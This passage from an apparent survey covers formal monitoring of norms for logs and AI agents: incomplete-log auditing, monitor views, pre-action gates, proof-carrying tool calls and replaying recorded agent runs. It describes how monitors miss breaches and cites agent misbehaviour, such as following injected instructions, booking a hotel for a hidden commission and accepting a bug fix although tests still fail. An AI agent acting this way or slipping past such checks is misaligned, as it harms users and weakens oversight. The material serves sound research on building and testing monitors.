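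Waiting for more log entries helps only when the missing information is about events that have not happened yet. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives monitors a separate verdict, "undefined", for cases where, from the monitor's point of view, no continuation of the visible log would either satisfy or violate the property. An auditor who gets this verdict knows to look for another source of information.

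### The reduce algorithm

Garg and colleagues do not force a verdict out of an incomplete log. Their algorithm, called reduce, takes a norm and a log and returns whatever part of the norm it could not check. It works as follows:

1. It finds the cases to which the norm applies. A norm about "every message" covers infinitely many possible messages, but only those that somebody sent matter, and the program can find these in the log. Before the audit, a separate check on the formula makes sure that such a search will always come to an end.
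2. In each case, it replaces every condition that the log settles with "true" or "false". It leaves the unknown conditions as they are.
3. It adds the original norm again for all cases other than those it has just examined, so that the next audit covers any new ones.

A few rules then simplify the result. For example, "true and φ" becomes φ, and "false and φ" becomes false. When more information arrives, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the remaining formula.

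Garg and colleagues prove that each round finishes and that the remainder is equivalent to the original norm, however the log grows. They also prove that the remainder contains only conditions whose truth is unknown, but an auditor could still be asked a question whose answer makes no difference to the verdict. For example, if a norm contains the words "the death was suspicious or it was not", reduce keeps both halves because the log doesn't show which is true.

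### The hospital norm, one round at a time

The hospital log contains one sending, at event 3, so reduce has one case to examine. The norm requires:

(doctor(C, P) ∧ treatment) ∨ ◆ consent

In the first round, the program has only the log. There is no consent at events 1, 2 or 3. If the hospital knows that the log records every consent, this alternative is false and drops out. The log doesn't give C's role, and "treatment" is a subjective predicate, so both conditions remain:

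doctor(C, P) ∧ treatment

If P might have signed a paper form last year, the program also has to allow for earlier consent that the log doesn't record. Otherwise, the agent might appear to have broken a norm that it kept.

In the second round, the hospital adds its staff directory, which shows that C was P's doctor. The directory must cover the time of the sending, since C could have taken over P's care the day after. With this condition true, one thing is left:

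treatment

No further round will remove it, so a person has to decide. The agent's label "treatment" makes the decision easy here, but only if the person trusts it. If the directory had shown that C was not P's doctor, the formula would have become false. Garg and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the recipient is not the patient's doctor, there is no consent, and the result is a violation.

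Their 30-day rule shows how several kinds of gap can combine. Patients may request their own records, and someone in the records department must reply as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice makes a request on day 3. An audit on day 7 finds no reply and returns a duty to reply by day 33. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message. The next audit confirms the date and Bob's role automatically, but a human must decide whether the message contains Alice's record, whether it was infeasible to reply on day 3, and whether it was infeasible on day 7. If the message is about something else, the algorithm allows for another reply arriving by day 33.

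If a log is complete up to the present and the norm has no subjective predicates, reduce behaves like an ordinary monitor. It returns "false" for a safety property exactly when a breach has occurred, and "true" for a co-safety property exactly when the good event has happened. It returns either result in the first audit after the breach or good event.

### How much of HIPAA could a program check?

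Garg and colleagues estimated how far this method would get with a real law. Their formal version of HIPAA has 84 clauses about sending health information, which contain 881 basic conditions. Of these, 578 are subjective. They estimate that modest design work, such as standard message formats, would let a program settle 402 of the subjective conditions. People would have to judge the other 176, or 20% of the total. Assuming that hospitals do the design work, the clauses divide as follows:

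| Conditions in the clause that a program could settle | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but less than 80% | 29 |
| Some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

So a program could fully check about one clause in five and settle at least 80% of the conditions in nearly half of the clauses. For the remaining clauses, it would still save the auditor from finding every message to which a clause applies.

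These figures are counts of conditions in a text, and they may be a poor measure of an auditor's workload. One subjective condition in a clause that applies to every message could take more time than twenty in a clause that rarely applies. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a better estimate would need data on how often each clause comes up. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs*, published later in 2011, presents an implementation and evaluation of the algorithm.

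A standard label lets a program read what a message is supposed to contain, but Garg and colleagues note that the label may not match the contents.

### When does a monitor see enough?

Monitors usually work with less than the full log. The software that feeds them may leave out fields for privacy or drop events that seem irrelevant. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the typical failure of runtime verification as one where the monitor correctly judges the events it receives, but the failure is not among them.

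Ferrando gives an exact condition for when a monitor's view is sufficient. Let τ and τ′ be any two logs that could occur in a given deployment. Let view(τ) be what the monitor receives from τ, and let answer(τ) be the correct answer to the question it has to decide. The view is sufficient if, for all such pairs:

view(τ) = view(τ′) → answer(τ) = answer(τ′)

If two logs look the same to the monitor, they must have the same correct answer. Ferrando proves that a monitor that is always right can exist if and only if this condition holds.

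Suppose first that a monitor is always right. Its output depends only on its view, so it gives the same output for any two logs that look the same to it. Since both outputs are right, the two logs have the same correct answer.

If the condition holds, all logs that produce the same view have the same correct answer. We can therefore list the correct answer for every possible view, and a monitor that looks up its view in this list is always right.

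The proof shows that such a monitor exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to build one, since the list could be infinitely long. It is most useful for showing that a task is impossible. For example, a hospital log can be identical whether or not C is P's doctor. If the purpose was treatment and there was no earlier consent, the correct answer depends on whether C is P's doctor, so no monitor that reads only this log can be right in both cases. Letting the monitor also read the directory removes this particular obstacle.

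Ferrando demonstrates the problem with an agent that handles computer incidents. The agent may send a report about an incident only after someone has approved it for that same incident. Approvals happen in the agent's local workflow, while reports go out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. The test used seven scripted sequences of actions with eight attempts to send a report, of which six were unsafe and two were safe. A second monitor checked the destination and text of each report throughout. Only the view of the monitor that checked approvals varied:

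| View of the approval monitor | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and reports, with the incident they belong to | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals and reports, without the incident | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, somebody had approved a report on incident A, and the agent then sent one on incident B. Without the incident numbers, this looks the same as a report on A being approved and sent. In the third row, the monitor received no record of any approvals, so it blocked everything. The test is small and no language model chose the actions, but it still shows that each of these views is insufficient, since one pair of logs is enough to show this.

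Removing events from a log can also change what a norm with a time limit means, even when the removal looks like routine tidying. One of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six steps, and the monitor counts only the steps it receives. If an approval came nine steps ago and a filter has dropped five diagnostic steps since then, the monitor counts four steps and accepts the approval.

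The condition also assumes that the monitor's inputs are accurate. In another scripted test, an earlier program classified a report as harmless although it contained a secret. One monitor received the classification without the text and let the report through. A second monitor, which read the text, caught it. Each monitor alone missed two of the test's six unsafe actions, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones.

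Ferrando's condition, like the rule against discrimination, compares pairs of logs, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a single log. A person has to think about which logs could occur and whether any two of them would look the same but need different answers. Ferrando's software checks that a monitor's configuration is well formed, but the people who deploy it have to make this judgement themselves.

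If the view is insufficient and nobody can improve it, a monitor that guards an action can block every ambiguous request, though this also blocks some safe ones. An auditor who works after the event can instead treat the ambiguity as an open question, as reduce does. The auditor's approach works better for norms about purpose, because a rule that blocked every transmission whose purpose was in doubt might block nearly all of them.

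### From detecting a breach to preventing one

A monitor that can recognise a breach can sometimes prevent it by checking each action before it takes effect. The distinction between attempts and effects therefore matters to the monitor's design as well as to the audit history. Suppose a monitor enforces "never make a request without approval", and it blocks an unapproved request. The agent has still attempted the request, so the rule is permanently violated. If the system blocks every action while any rule is violated, the agent can never act again, even after it obtains an approval.

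That may be what the operator wants after a serious incident. If not, resetting the monitor is risky, because the reset may also erase its record of an approval or the withdrawal of one. Ferrando suggests that the gate instead check whether the requested action, added to the effects that have actually occurred, would break the rule. After a blocked request, the agent can then try again properly. A separate audit monitor can keep the record of the failed attempt.

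Ferrando proves that such a gate prevents every breach of a safety property under four assumptions:

1. Every action that could have an effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate handles actions one at a time, so it always checks against the true history.
3. It rejects every action that would break the rule, and no action can go ahead before it has answered.
4. A rejected action really is stopped, and so is any action for which the gate fails to give an answer.

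The rule is unbroken at the start because nothing has happened yet. A blocked action changes nothing, and the gate allows an action only if it doesn't break the rule. So the rule remains unbroken after any number of actions.

The proof is simple, but making its assumptions true is harder. The first fails if the agent has a second route to the mail server. The second fails if an agent requests two payments at the same moment, each within its spending limit but together above it, and the gate checks both against the same balance. The third can fail if the gate sees too little to recognise a forbidden action. The fourth fails in many systems because they let an action through when a check takes too long.

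Even a perfect gate can enforce only norms that an agent breaks by acting. The 30-day rule is a safety property because a finite log can show a missed deadline, but an agent breaks the rule by doing nothing, so the gate has no action to block. For the same reason, AgenticRei can only raise an alarm when an agent fails to file a transaction report.

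## What does a theorem prover add?

In Neufeld's normative supervisor, a theorem prover works out which moves in a game break the rules. A prover can also show that a checking program is correct, that the steps of a plan fit together, or that an action will comply with an agreement. In each case, it shows that a conclusion follows from premises, as someone has written them in the prover's language. Software checks every step of the proof, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, only that the premises are true and that the formulas mean what the original rule meant.

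### From a traffic law to a verified checker

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, started from the paragraph on overtaking in the German road traffic code. They turned three of its rules into temporal formulas:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| A driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone following | □(begin-overtaking → safe-distance-behind) |
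| The driver must return to the right lane as soon as possible | □(merging ↔ safe-to-return) |
| The driver must not obstruct the slower vehicle | □(finish-overtaking → safe-distance-behind) |

Most of the work was in defining the terms used in the formulas. The law doesn't define "endanger", and a car's recorder stores only positions, speeds and accelerations. German courts and legal commentaries let an overtaking driver make a following car slow down if that car can do so safely. The rear car must have enough room to stop in time if the car in front suddenly brakes, but they set no fixed distance.

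Rizaldi and colleagues turned this into a calculation. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car carries on at the same speed for its reaction time δ before braking too. In the simplest case, the gap is safe if

gap > v_r·δ + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and b_r and b_f are their hardest braking. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance that the front car covers. Comparing the stopping points is not always enough. If the rear car is faster but has better brakes, the two paths can cross while both cars are still moving, even though the calculated stopping points are in the right order. Such cases need a larger gap. Rizaldi and colleagues proved in Isabelle that their checker, which covers all the cases, returns "safe" exactly when the two cars would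 never collide.

They also had to define overtaking. They described each lane by its two edges and the car by a rectangle, and picked out four moments: the car first touches the lane divider, fully enters the left lane, touches the divider again, and is fully back in the right lane. A second proof shows that the program identifies these moments correctly. Isabelle then generated the monitor's code from the verified definitions.

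The test used a single simulated manoeuvre from a published controller for autonomous cars. The car starts at 16.7 metres per second, about 60 km/h, behind a slower vehicle. Another car follows in the left lane at the same speed, about 20 metres back. All the vehicles have a reaction time of one second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Two cars at equal speeds need the same distance to brake, so the safe gap is the distance covered during the one-second reaction time, 16.7 metres. The manoeuvre satisfied the first and third rules but broke the second.

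The car satisfied one half of the second formula, "merging → safe-to-return", because it began to merge only when it was safe. It broke the other half, "safe-to-return → merging", which requires a car to merge whenever merging is safe. The controller may have waited too long, but the formula also looks too strict. The definitions make "merging" true only at the moment the car touches the divider on its way back. A driver who pulled in at the first safe moment would therefore break the rule an instant later, when the gap was still safe but the merge had already begun. Rizaldi and colleagues suggest a logic with time limits, which could allow the driver a short delay.

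The proofs also leave Isabelle's code generator and the rounding of numbers to be trusted, since the proofs are about exact real numbers and the generated program used approximate ones. The braking limits have to be trusted too, because they are inputs. If a wet road halves a car's braking power, the checker will be wrong unless somebody changes the figure.

### Recorded traffic

An earlier version of the safe-distance checker had already run on recorded traffic from US Highway 101. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, took the rule from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. They note that, since Isabelle checks the reasoning, users only have to trust the specification of safe distance. That specification assumed a reaction time of zero, because an autonomous car can react almost instantly. For two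 cars with equal speeds and equal brakes, this assumption reduces the required gap from 16.7 metres to zero, so the checker would pass a car driving almost bumper to bumper. Isabelle accepted the proofs for both versions, and choosing between them for a given vehicle requires a judgement about drivers. Rizaldi and Immler published the earlier proofs in 2020 in an online Isabelle archive, so others can recheck them.

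*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, covers more of the law. It lists nine rules for German motorways, including rules on speed, stopping and leaving a lane for emergency vehicles, and evaluates the formal rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Its safe-distance rule adds an exception to the simpler version. If another driver cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the car behind has a set time to restore the distance. Without this exception, a monitor would report a violation by the driver behind even though the other driver caused it, and a proof that the monitor applied its formula correctly would not reveal the problem.

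### Proofs about an agent's plan

A prover can reason about where a braking car will stop because the car's movement follows known equations, but nobody has such equations for a language model's next action. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an assumption in place of such equations. Its three-layer software uses Lean to check workflows, which are written plans that divide an agent's task into steps. Each step has an instruction in plain language and a list of the variables it reads and writes.

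The first layer checks the structure of the plan, much as a compiler checks a program. It can find a step that the agent can never reach, or one that reads a variable no earlier step has produced.

The second layer gives each step a contract, with a precondition that must hold before the step and a postcondition that should hold after it. A language model writes these conditions from the plain-language instructions, and Lean checks that the earlier steps establish every precondition. In one workflow for repairing software, the steps did not share a conversation history, so the step that verified the repair had no access to evidence it needed from a previous step. Lean can find such a fault before the agent runs.

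This check relies on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call LLMExec. For every step s and every situation Π:

if Π satisfies the precondition of s, then the model can carry out s and reach a situation Π′ that satisfies the postcondition of s

The assumption is only that the model can do this, not that it always will. If a workflow passes the check, its steps therefore fit together, provided that each step works. An agent may still fail when following it. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may also succeed with a workflow that failed the check.

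The third layer uses the log of an actual run to check whether each step met its contract. Lean evaluates conditions that have an exact definition, such as whether an output follows a required format. Ordinary programs check facts outside Lean, such as whether a web address works. A language model judges conditions that are stated only in plain language. Its verdicts are not proofs, and no theorem limits how often they are wrong. These plain-language conditions resemble the subjective predicates of Garg and colleagues, with a language model in place of the human auditor.

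In one example, an agent tried to fix a bug in Django, a widely used web framework. It fixed only a symptom, and its verification step accepted the fix although some tests still failed. The third layer traced the failure to that step. A language model then rewrote the instruction to make the agent follow the error to its source and run the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded.

To test the second layer, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows and their contracts. For each of two tasks, they randomly picked three workflows that passed the check and three that failed, then ran them all with five other language models. The programming problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in software projects, and each would take a human engineer more than an hour.

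| Task | Solved with passing workflows | Solved with failing workflows | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points (10.00 to 19.60) |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points (5.66 to 13.07) |

Passing the check is clearly associated with better results. However, each group had only three workflows, and the passing ones for programming also tended to have more precise variables and better retry loops. The check may just identify workflows that are well written in general. A stronger test would fix only the fault that Lean reported and rerun the same workflow.

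Wang and colleagues also used the third layer's results to rewrite workflows after failed runs. This raised the share of programming problems solved by an average of 7.47 percentage points, but some of that gain may come from having another attempt. They made a fairer comparison on 20 of the paper questions that the agents had first got wrong. The share solved was about 7 points higher when the rewriting used the formal diagnosis than when a language model did it alone.

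### A proof with every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, make no assumptions about the model. In their framework, an agent works under a formal contract and must attach a proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove to show that the call will comply with the contract whatever response comes back. It then checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

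In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract has three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It sends the passport only to the consulate.
- It books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so the agent tries to book a room there. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to prove is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded answer. It then finds that the Hotel Aurora has a rating of 8 and books a night there for 900 euros, with a proof that the booking meets all three conditions. Later, the agent receives a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock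 rejects the call to send it because the address is not the consulate's.

The Airlock detected neither the commission nor the fraud, and it didn't need to, because both led to calls that would have broken the contract. The contract doesn't cover the agent's reasons for choosing a hotel, so if the Belvedere had received a 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission and still had a valid proof.

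Ferrando's gate has to determine whether an action would break a rule, whereas the Airlock only checks a proof that the agent has to find. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a contract can include conditions that a gate could not decide on the spot. But the Airlock also blocks harmless calls that the agent can't prove are harmless.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold throughout the task for every possible agent, including a malicious one. The parties still have to trust several things:

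- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
- The Airlock's software works as intended. The parties can inspect the code and verify remotely that this version is running.
- The agent has no way to reach the outside world except through the contract's tools.
- The descriptions of the tools are accurate. If a booking tool's stated price is supposed to include all fees, but a hotel charges extra, the family may pay more than 2,000 euros even though every proof was correct.

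None of these assumptions is about the agent, so the parties can examine them once and then use any agent. The hotel ratings need separate attention because a language model with a fixed prompt produces them from photos and reviews, and the contract treats them as true. If fake reviews raise a bad hotel's rating to 8, the agent can book that hotel without breaking the contract.

### What the COMPAS check proved

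A correct proof can also have little to do with the question that prompted it. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) examined COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a system that predicts loan approvals. They wrote five ethical rules for each system and tested them with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. COMPAS failed three rules and the loan system failed two. They conclude that neither system is ethical.

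The solver received rows from public datasets, not the systems themselves. Priya and Rao acknowledge this and make no claims about the systems' internal workings or deployed versions. They had to find something in the dataset to represent each term in the rules.

| Rule | What represents it in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The loan system gives every applicant a decision | The applicant is "approved or not approved" | Satisfied |
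| Rejected loan applicants may appeal | "May appeal" is true of everyone whose application failed | Satisfied |
| Similar loan applicants get the same outcome | Applicants with similar credit scores and incomes get the same outcome | Not satisfied |
| People whom COMPAS labels as likely reoffenders may appeal | "May appeal" is true of everyone in the risk category "High" | Satisfied |

The first rule can't fail, because "approved or not approved" is true even of an applicant who never gets an answer. The results about appeals contain no information about them. The third result is more useful because it shows that at least two applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Priya and Rao attribute this to gender, but the formula doesn't mention gender, and two men could violate it.

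The paper gives a proof for one of the COMPAS failures. The rule is that COMPAS must assess people without using sensitive attributes such as race. The formula for the solver is "if COMPAS does not consider a person's sensitive attributes, it assesses that person". In the data, being African-American represents the use of sensitive attributes, and a 1 in the "is_recid" column represents an assessment. The solver therefore tested whether everyone who is not African-American has a 1 in that column.

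Priya and Rao describe a 1 in the column as a prediction of another crime. In the COMPAS data that the news organisation ProPublica published, the column records whether the person did reoffend. This would explain their example of a violation, a person with a 1 in the column and a risk score of only 1. On either reading, one white defendant with a 0 in the column makes the formula false. The solver correctly rejected it, but the result doesn't show whether COMPAS used race.

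### From prose to formula

A prover can't detect this kind of mistake, because its input doesn't include the prose rule. The risk grows as language models take over the translation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey on automated driving, lists TR2MTL, a tool that uses a language model to turn traffic rules into temporal logic.

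Wang and colleagues hand-checked 1,460 conditions in the contracts a language model had written for their 12 test workflows and found 36 mistakes, or about 2.5%. Correcting the mistakes did not change whether any workflow passed. But all 36 made a condition too weak, and in a norm for an agent, a condition that is too weak lets breaches go undetected. At the same rate, the 881 basic conditions that Garg and colleagues found in HIPAA would contain about 22 errors. The true number could well be higher, since a statute is usually harder to translate than a step in a plan.

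People make such mistakes too, and another of the COMPAS rules shows how far a formula can drift from its source. In prose, COMPAS may not label people as likely reoffenders on the basis of race. Priya and Rao's formula forbids the following statement for every person:

African-American → labelled a likely reoffender

In standard deontic logic, which they use, forbidding a statement means that its opposite ought to be true. "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The formula therefore means that, for every person in the dataset:

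O(African-American ∧ ¬labelled a likely reoffender)

The rule requires everyone to be African-American and nobody to get the label. A single white defendant breaks it, regardless of how COMPAS works. A dataset of only African-Americans with low scores would satisfy it, even if COMPAS had used race in every case.

Priya and Rao's explanation of the rule is much better than their formula. They write that the outcome should stay the same if the sensitive attributes change. Like the rule for job applicants in the previous section, this compares two runs, so an auditor would have to run COMPAS twice on the same record with only the race changed.

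A few invented cases with obvious answers can expose many of these errors before anyone attempts a proof. The overtaking formula can be tested on a driver who merges at the first safe moment, the loan rules on an applicant who never hears back, and the COMPAS formula on a white defendant whom the system treated fairly. If a formula gives the wrong answer, the translation is wrong.

Maierhofer and colleagues first write a precise version of each rule in ordinary language, which lawyers can compare with the statute and court decisions, and then turn it into a formula. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest templates for common clauses, such as limits on payments, so that people can review a translation once and use it in many contracts.

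## How well do monitors work on recorded runs of AI agents?

A formula that gives the right answers on invented cases still has to work on the logs that agents actually leave behind. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by replaying three published collections of agent runs through a monitor, without running any agents. This makes the test cheap and easy to repeat, but it cannot show what an agent would have done after a monitor blocked one of its actions. The three collections are:

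- AgentDojo has about 36,700 runs of agents that handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. In many of them, the material that the agent reads contains a hostile instruction, and a label records whether the agent carried it out.
- STAC, which supplied the deletion example in the first section, has 483 attacks and no harmless runs.
- R-Judge has 301 unsafe and 270 safe records of agents in many settings, including a few that control household devices.

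### From tool calls to events

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which adds variables and time limits to the temporal operators. Variables let a rule tie an approval to a particular file or payee, and time limits let it require that a consent is less than 24 hours old.

Their five general rules all have the same form as the deletion rule: an action of a risky type needs an earlier approval.

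| Type of action | Typical words in the tool's name |
|---|---|
| Destroying something | delete, cancel, purge |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock |
| Moving money | transfer, pay |
| Sending data out | send, share, upload |
| Operating a device or changing settings | set, execute, adjust |

The program that translates tool calls into events looks for such words. It finds approvals the same way, by looking for words like "confirm" and "authorize".

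This method is crude, and at first it misclassified some tools. The list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", so the program counted a tool named "invite_user_to_slack" as an approval. Each call to that tool suppressed every later alarm in the run. The program also classified some tools that only read data as risky. Correcting both errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. When Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand, the program's labels matched theirs on 47.

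A monitor called MonPoly then checked the events. On STAC, it raised an alarm at the final, harmful step of 347 attacks. VeriMon, a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a correctness proof in Isabelle, flagged the same 347. So did DejaVu, a separately developed monitor that uses a different method. This agreement makes a mistake in applying the formulas unlikely, but it could not expose an error like the one with "ack", because all three monitors received the same translated events.

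Speed was not a problem. On longer logs MonPoly processed more than 400,000 events per second.

### What the five rules caught

| Collection | Harmful runs with an alarm | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo figures come from runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and count only the attacks that succeeded. Kekatos and colleagues use "benign firing rate" to mean the share of harmless runs that trigger an alarm. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%, because there were so few harmless runs. Across the 22 models in AgentDojo, detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and benign firing rates from 16.7% to 34.8%.

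In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it came at that call, which would still be early enough if the monitor checks calls before they take effect. Detection was low on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records are harmful for what the agent wrote, such as bad advice, and the five rules cover only types of action.

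The monitor's alarm rates on AgentDojo show that its rules were detecting payments and exports, whether or not an attack caused them. On banking tasks, it raised an alarm in 97.4% of successful attacks but also in 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is both the attacker's goal and the agent's job. On travel tasks, which involve few payments or exports, the rates were only 16.5% and 11.1%.

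The rules could not have done better because AgentDojo contains no approvals. In a log without approvals, the deletion rule is equivalent to □ ∀a ¬destructive(a), or "never delete anything". A list of risky words would have produced the same verdicts without temporal logic.

The alarms on harmless runs were correct under the rules as written, because the agent took a risky action with no approval in the log. The user had usually asked for the action in the opening message, but the rules don't count a request as an approval. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help people choose which runs to review, but raise too many alarms to be used for blocking actions automatically.

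### A rule about the payee

A more specific rule uses information that the banking logs do contain:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆known(p))

Suppose a rule lets an agent transfer money to a payee only if that payee has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. In two runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. It pays a supplier from the transaction history in the first run and an account missing from that history in the second. The final calls look alike, but the first payment follows the rule and the second triggers an alarm.

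Kekatos and colleagues compared the payee rule with the general rule on moving money, using GPT-4o's banking runs. The payee rule fired in 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule, but it also detected fewer successful attacks (70.0%, compared with 79.2%). (The earlier banking figures are higher because they combine all five rules.) An alarm from the payee rule is about 2.9 times as likely in a successful attack as in a harmless run, compared with 1.8 times for the general rule.

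In GPT-4o's runs, the drop in false alarms comes from only 5 of 25 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled 700 harmless banking runs from all the models, and found that the payee rule removed 75 alarms and added none. They report this as highly significant, but the payee rule could not have added any, since it raises an alarm only where the general rule already does. The size of the reduction is more informative. False alarms fell by about 11 percentage points in the pooled runs, roughly half the 20-point drop in GPT-4o's runs.

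The improvement also shrinks when the payee rule is one of several. Kekatos and colleagues put it and a similar rule for email recipients into the full set of rules. Across all four kinds of task, the share of harmless runs that set off the monitor fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because many of these runs still broke another rule. Detection hardly changed.

Under the payee rule, the verdict depends on earlier log entries, and a monitor can't be more trustworthy than the source of the facts it reads.

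### What the recordings leave out

Kekatos and colleagues checked how often each collection records the information that such rules need:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Time of each event | None | None | None |
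| State before and after | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

The reduce algorithm of Garg and colleagues would leave a verdict undecided if an approval might be missing from the log, whereas these monitors treat an unrecorded approval as one that never happened.

In AgentDojo that assumption is probably right. The user sends one message at the start of each run and never gets a chance to approve what the agent proposes, so better software could not recover the missing approvals. STAC runs average 2.61 user messages. A text search of those messages found language that grants permission in 39 of the 483 runs, but it came before the harmful step in only three.

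Approvals are much more common in tau-bench, a set of customer-service conversations in which the agent's instructions require it to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. Users send an average of 7.08 messages per run, and in 1,039 of the 1,980 runs (52.5%) they give explicit permission before the change. Each permission follows an agent message with no tool calls, so it looks like an answer to a proposal.

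About 89% of the tau-bench runs change some data, and the search found no earlier permission in roughly four in ten of those. Some of these agents may have broken their instructions, but the search may also have missed unusually worded confirmations. Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on tau-bench because it has no attacks. They suggest that the most useful new dataset would combine tau-bench's kind of conversation with AgentDojo's attack labels.

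Rules with time limits also couldn't be tested on the recorded runs, because none of the three collections has timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues instead wrote their own logs, in which MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged one after 48 hours. It also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 logs that they generated from their rules. These tests confirm that MonPoly handles time limits correctly, but they don't measure how often real agents exceed them.

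To make such rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent software record twelve fields for every event:

- the timestamp, the session and the actor
- the tool, the action, its object and its recipient
- the state of the system before and after the action
- the number of the approval, the source of the information, and the trust domain that the source belongs to

They note that the software already has all of this information when an agent calls a tool, so recording it would take little extra work. But an approval field is useful only if someone has a chance to approve. For the hospital norm, the record would show whether P consented before the agent sent the file, though it has no field for the agent's purpose in sending it.

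### Scoring a whole procedure

The monitors above return a verdict on each rule. *AgentLTL* also measures how closely an agent followed a whole procedure, using a weighted set of rules:

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

The score gives a weight of 4 to the overall order of the calls, 3 each to the order of particular pairs and the number of calls, 2 to choosing the right branch, 1.5 to arguments taken from the prompt, and 1 to exact arguments. If a procedure has one rule of each kind, the weights add up to 14.5, and an agent that breaks only the rule on overall order scores 1 − 4/14.5, or about 0.72. The designers chose these weights, and a hospital might weight a single missed safety check more heavily than everything else.

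The software can also check each call before it takes effect, but it has to wait until the run ends to check rules that require something to happen eventually.

The paper compares two responses to a violation. "Block and warn" stops the call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call. "Soft-block" stops the call too, but doesn't let a repeated call through, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Seven models attempted arithmetic procedures of 2 to 50 calls, using tools with uninformative names such as "tool_a":

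| Model | Score without checks | Block and warn | Soft-block | Correct answers without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% |
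| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% |

Warnings improved the scores of five models. Three models scored lowest with soft-block (four, according to the paper's text), because an agent can't recover from its mistakes once the run is over.

An agent can answer correctly without following the required order of steps. Without checks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. The rules for each task came from a single reference run, so some of the required order may not have mattered for the result. But order does matter in a clinic that requires a check for contraindications before any recommendation, even when the recommendation is right.

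Another experiment used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its share of correct answers on the full set of tasks rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its score rose from 0.562 to 0.775. It also improved on two kinds of procedure not seen in training. The score made up only half of the training reward. The other half rewarded correct answers and similarity to the reference run, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the rules.

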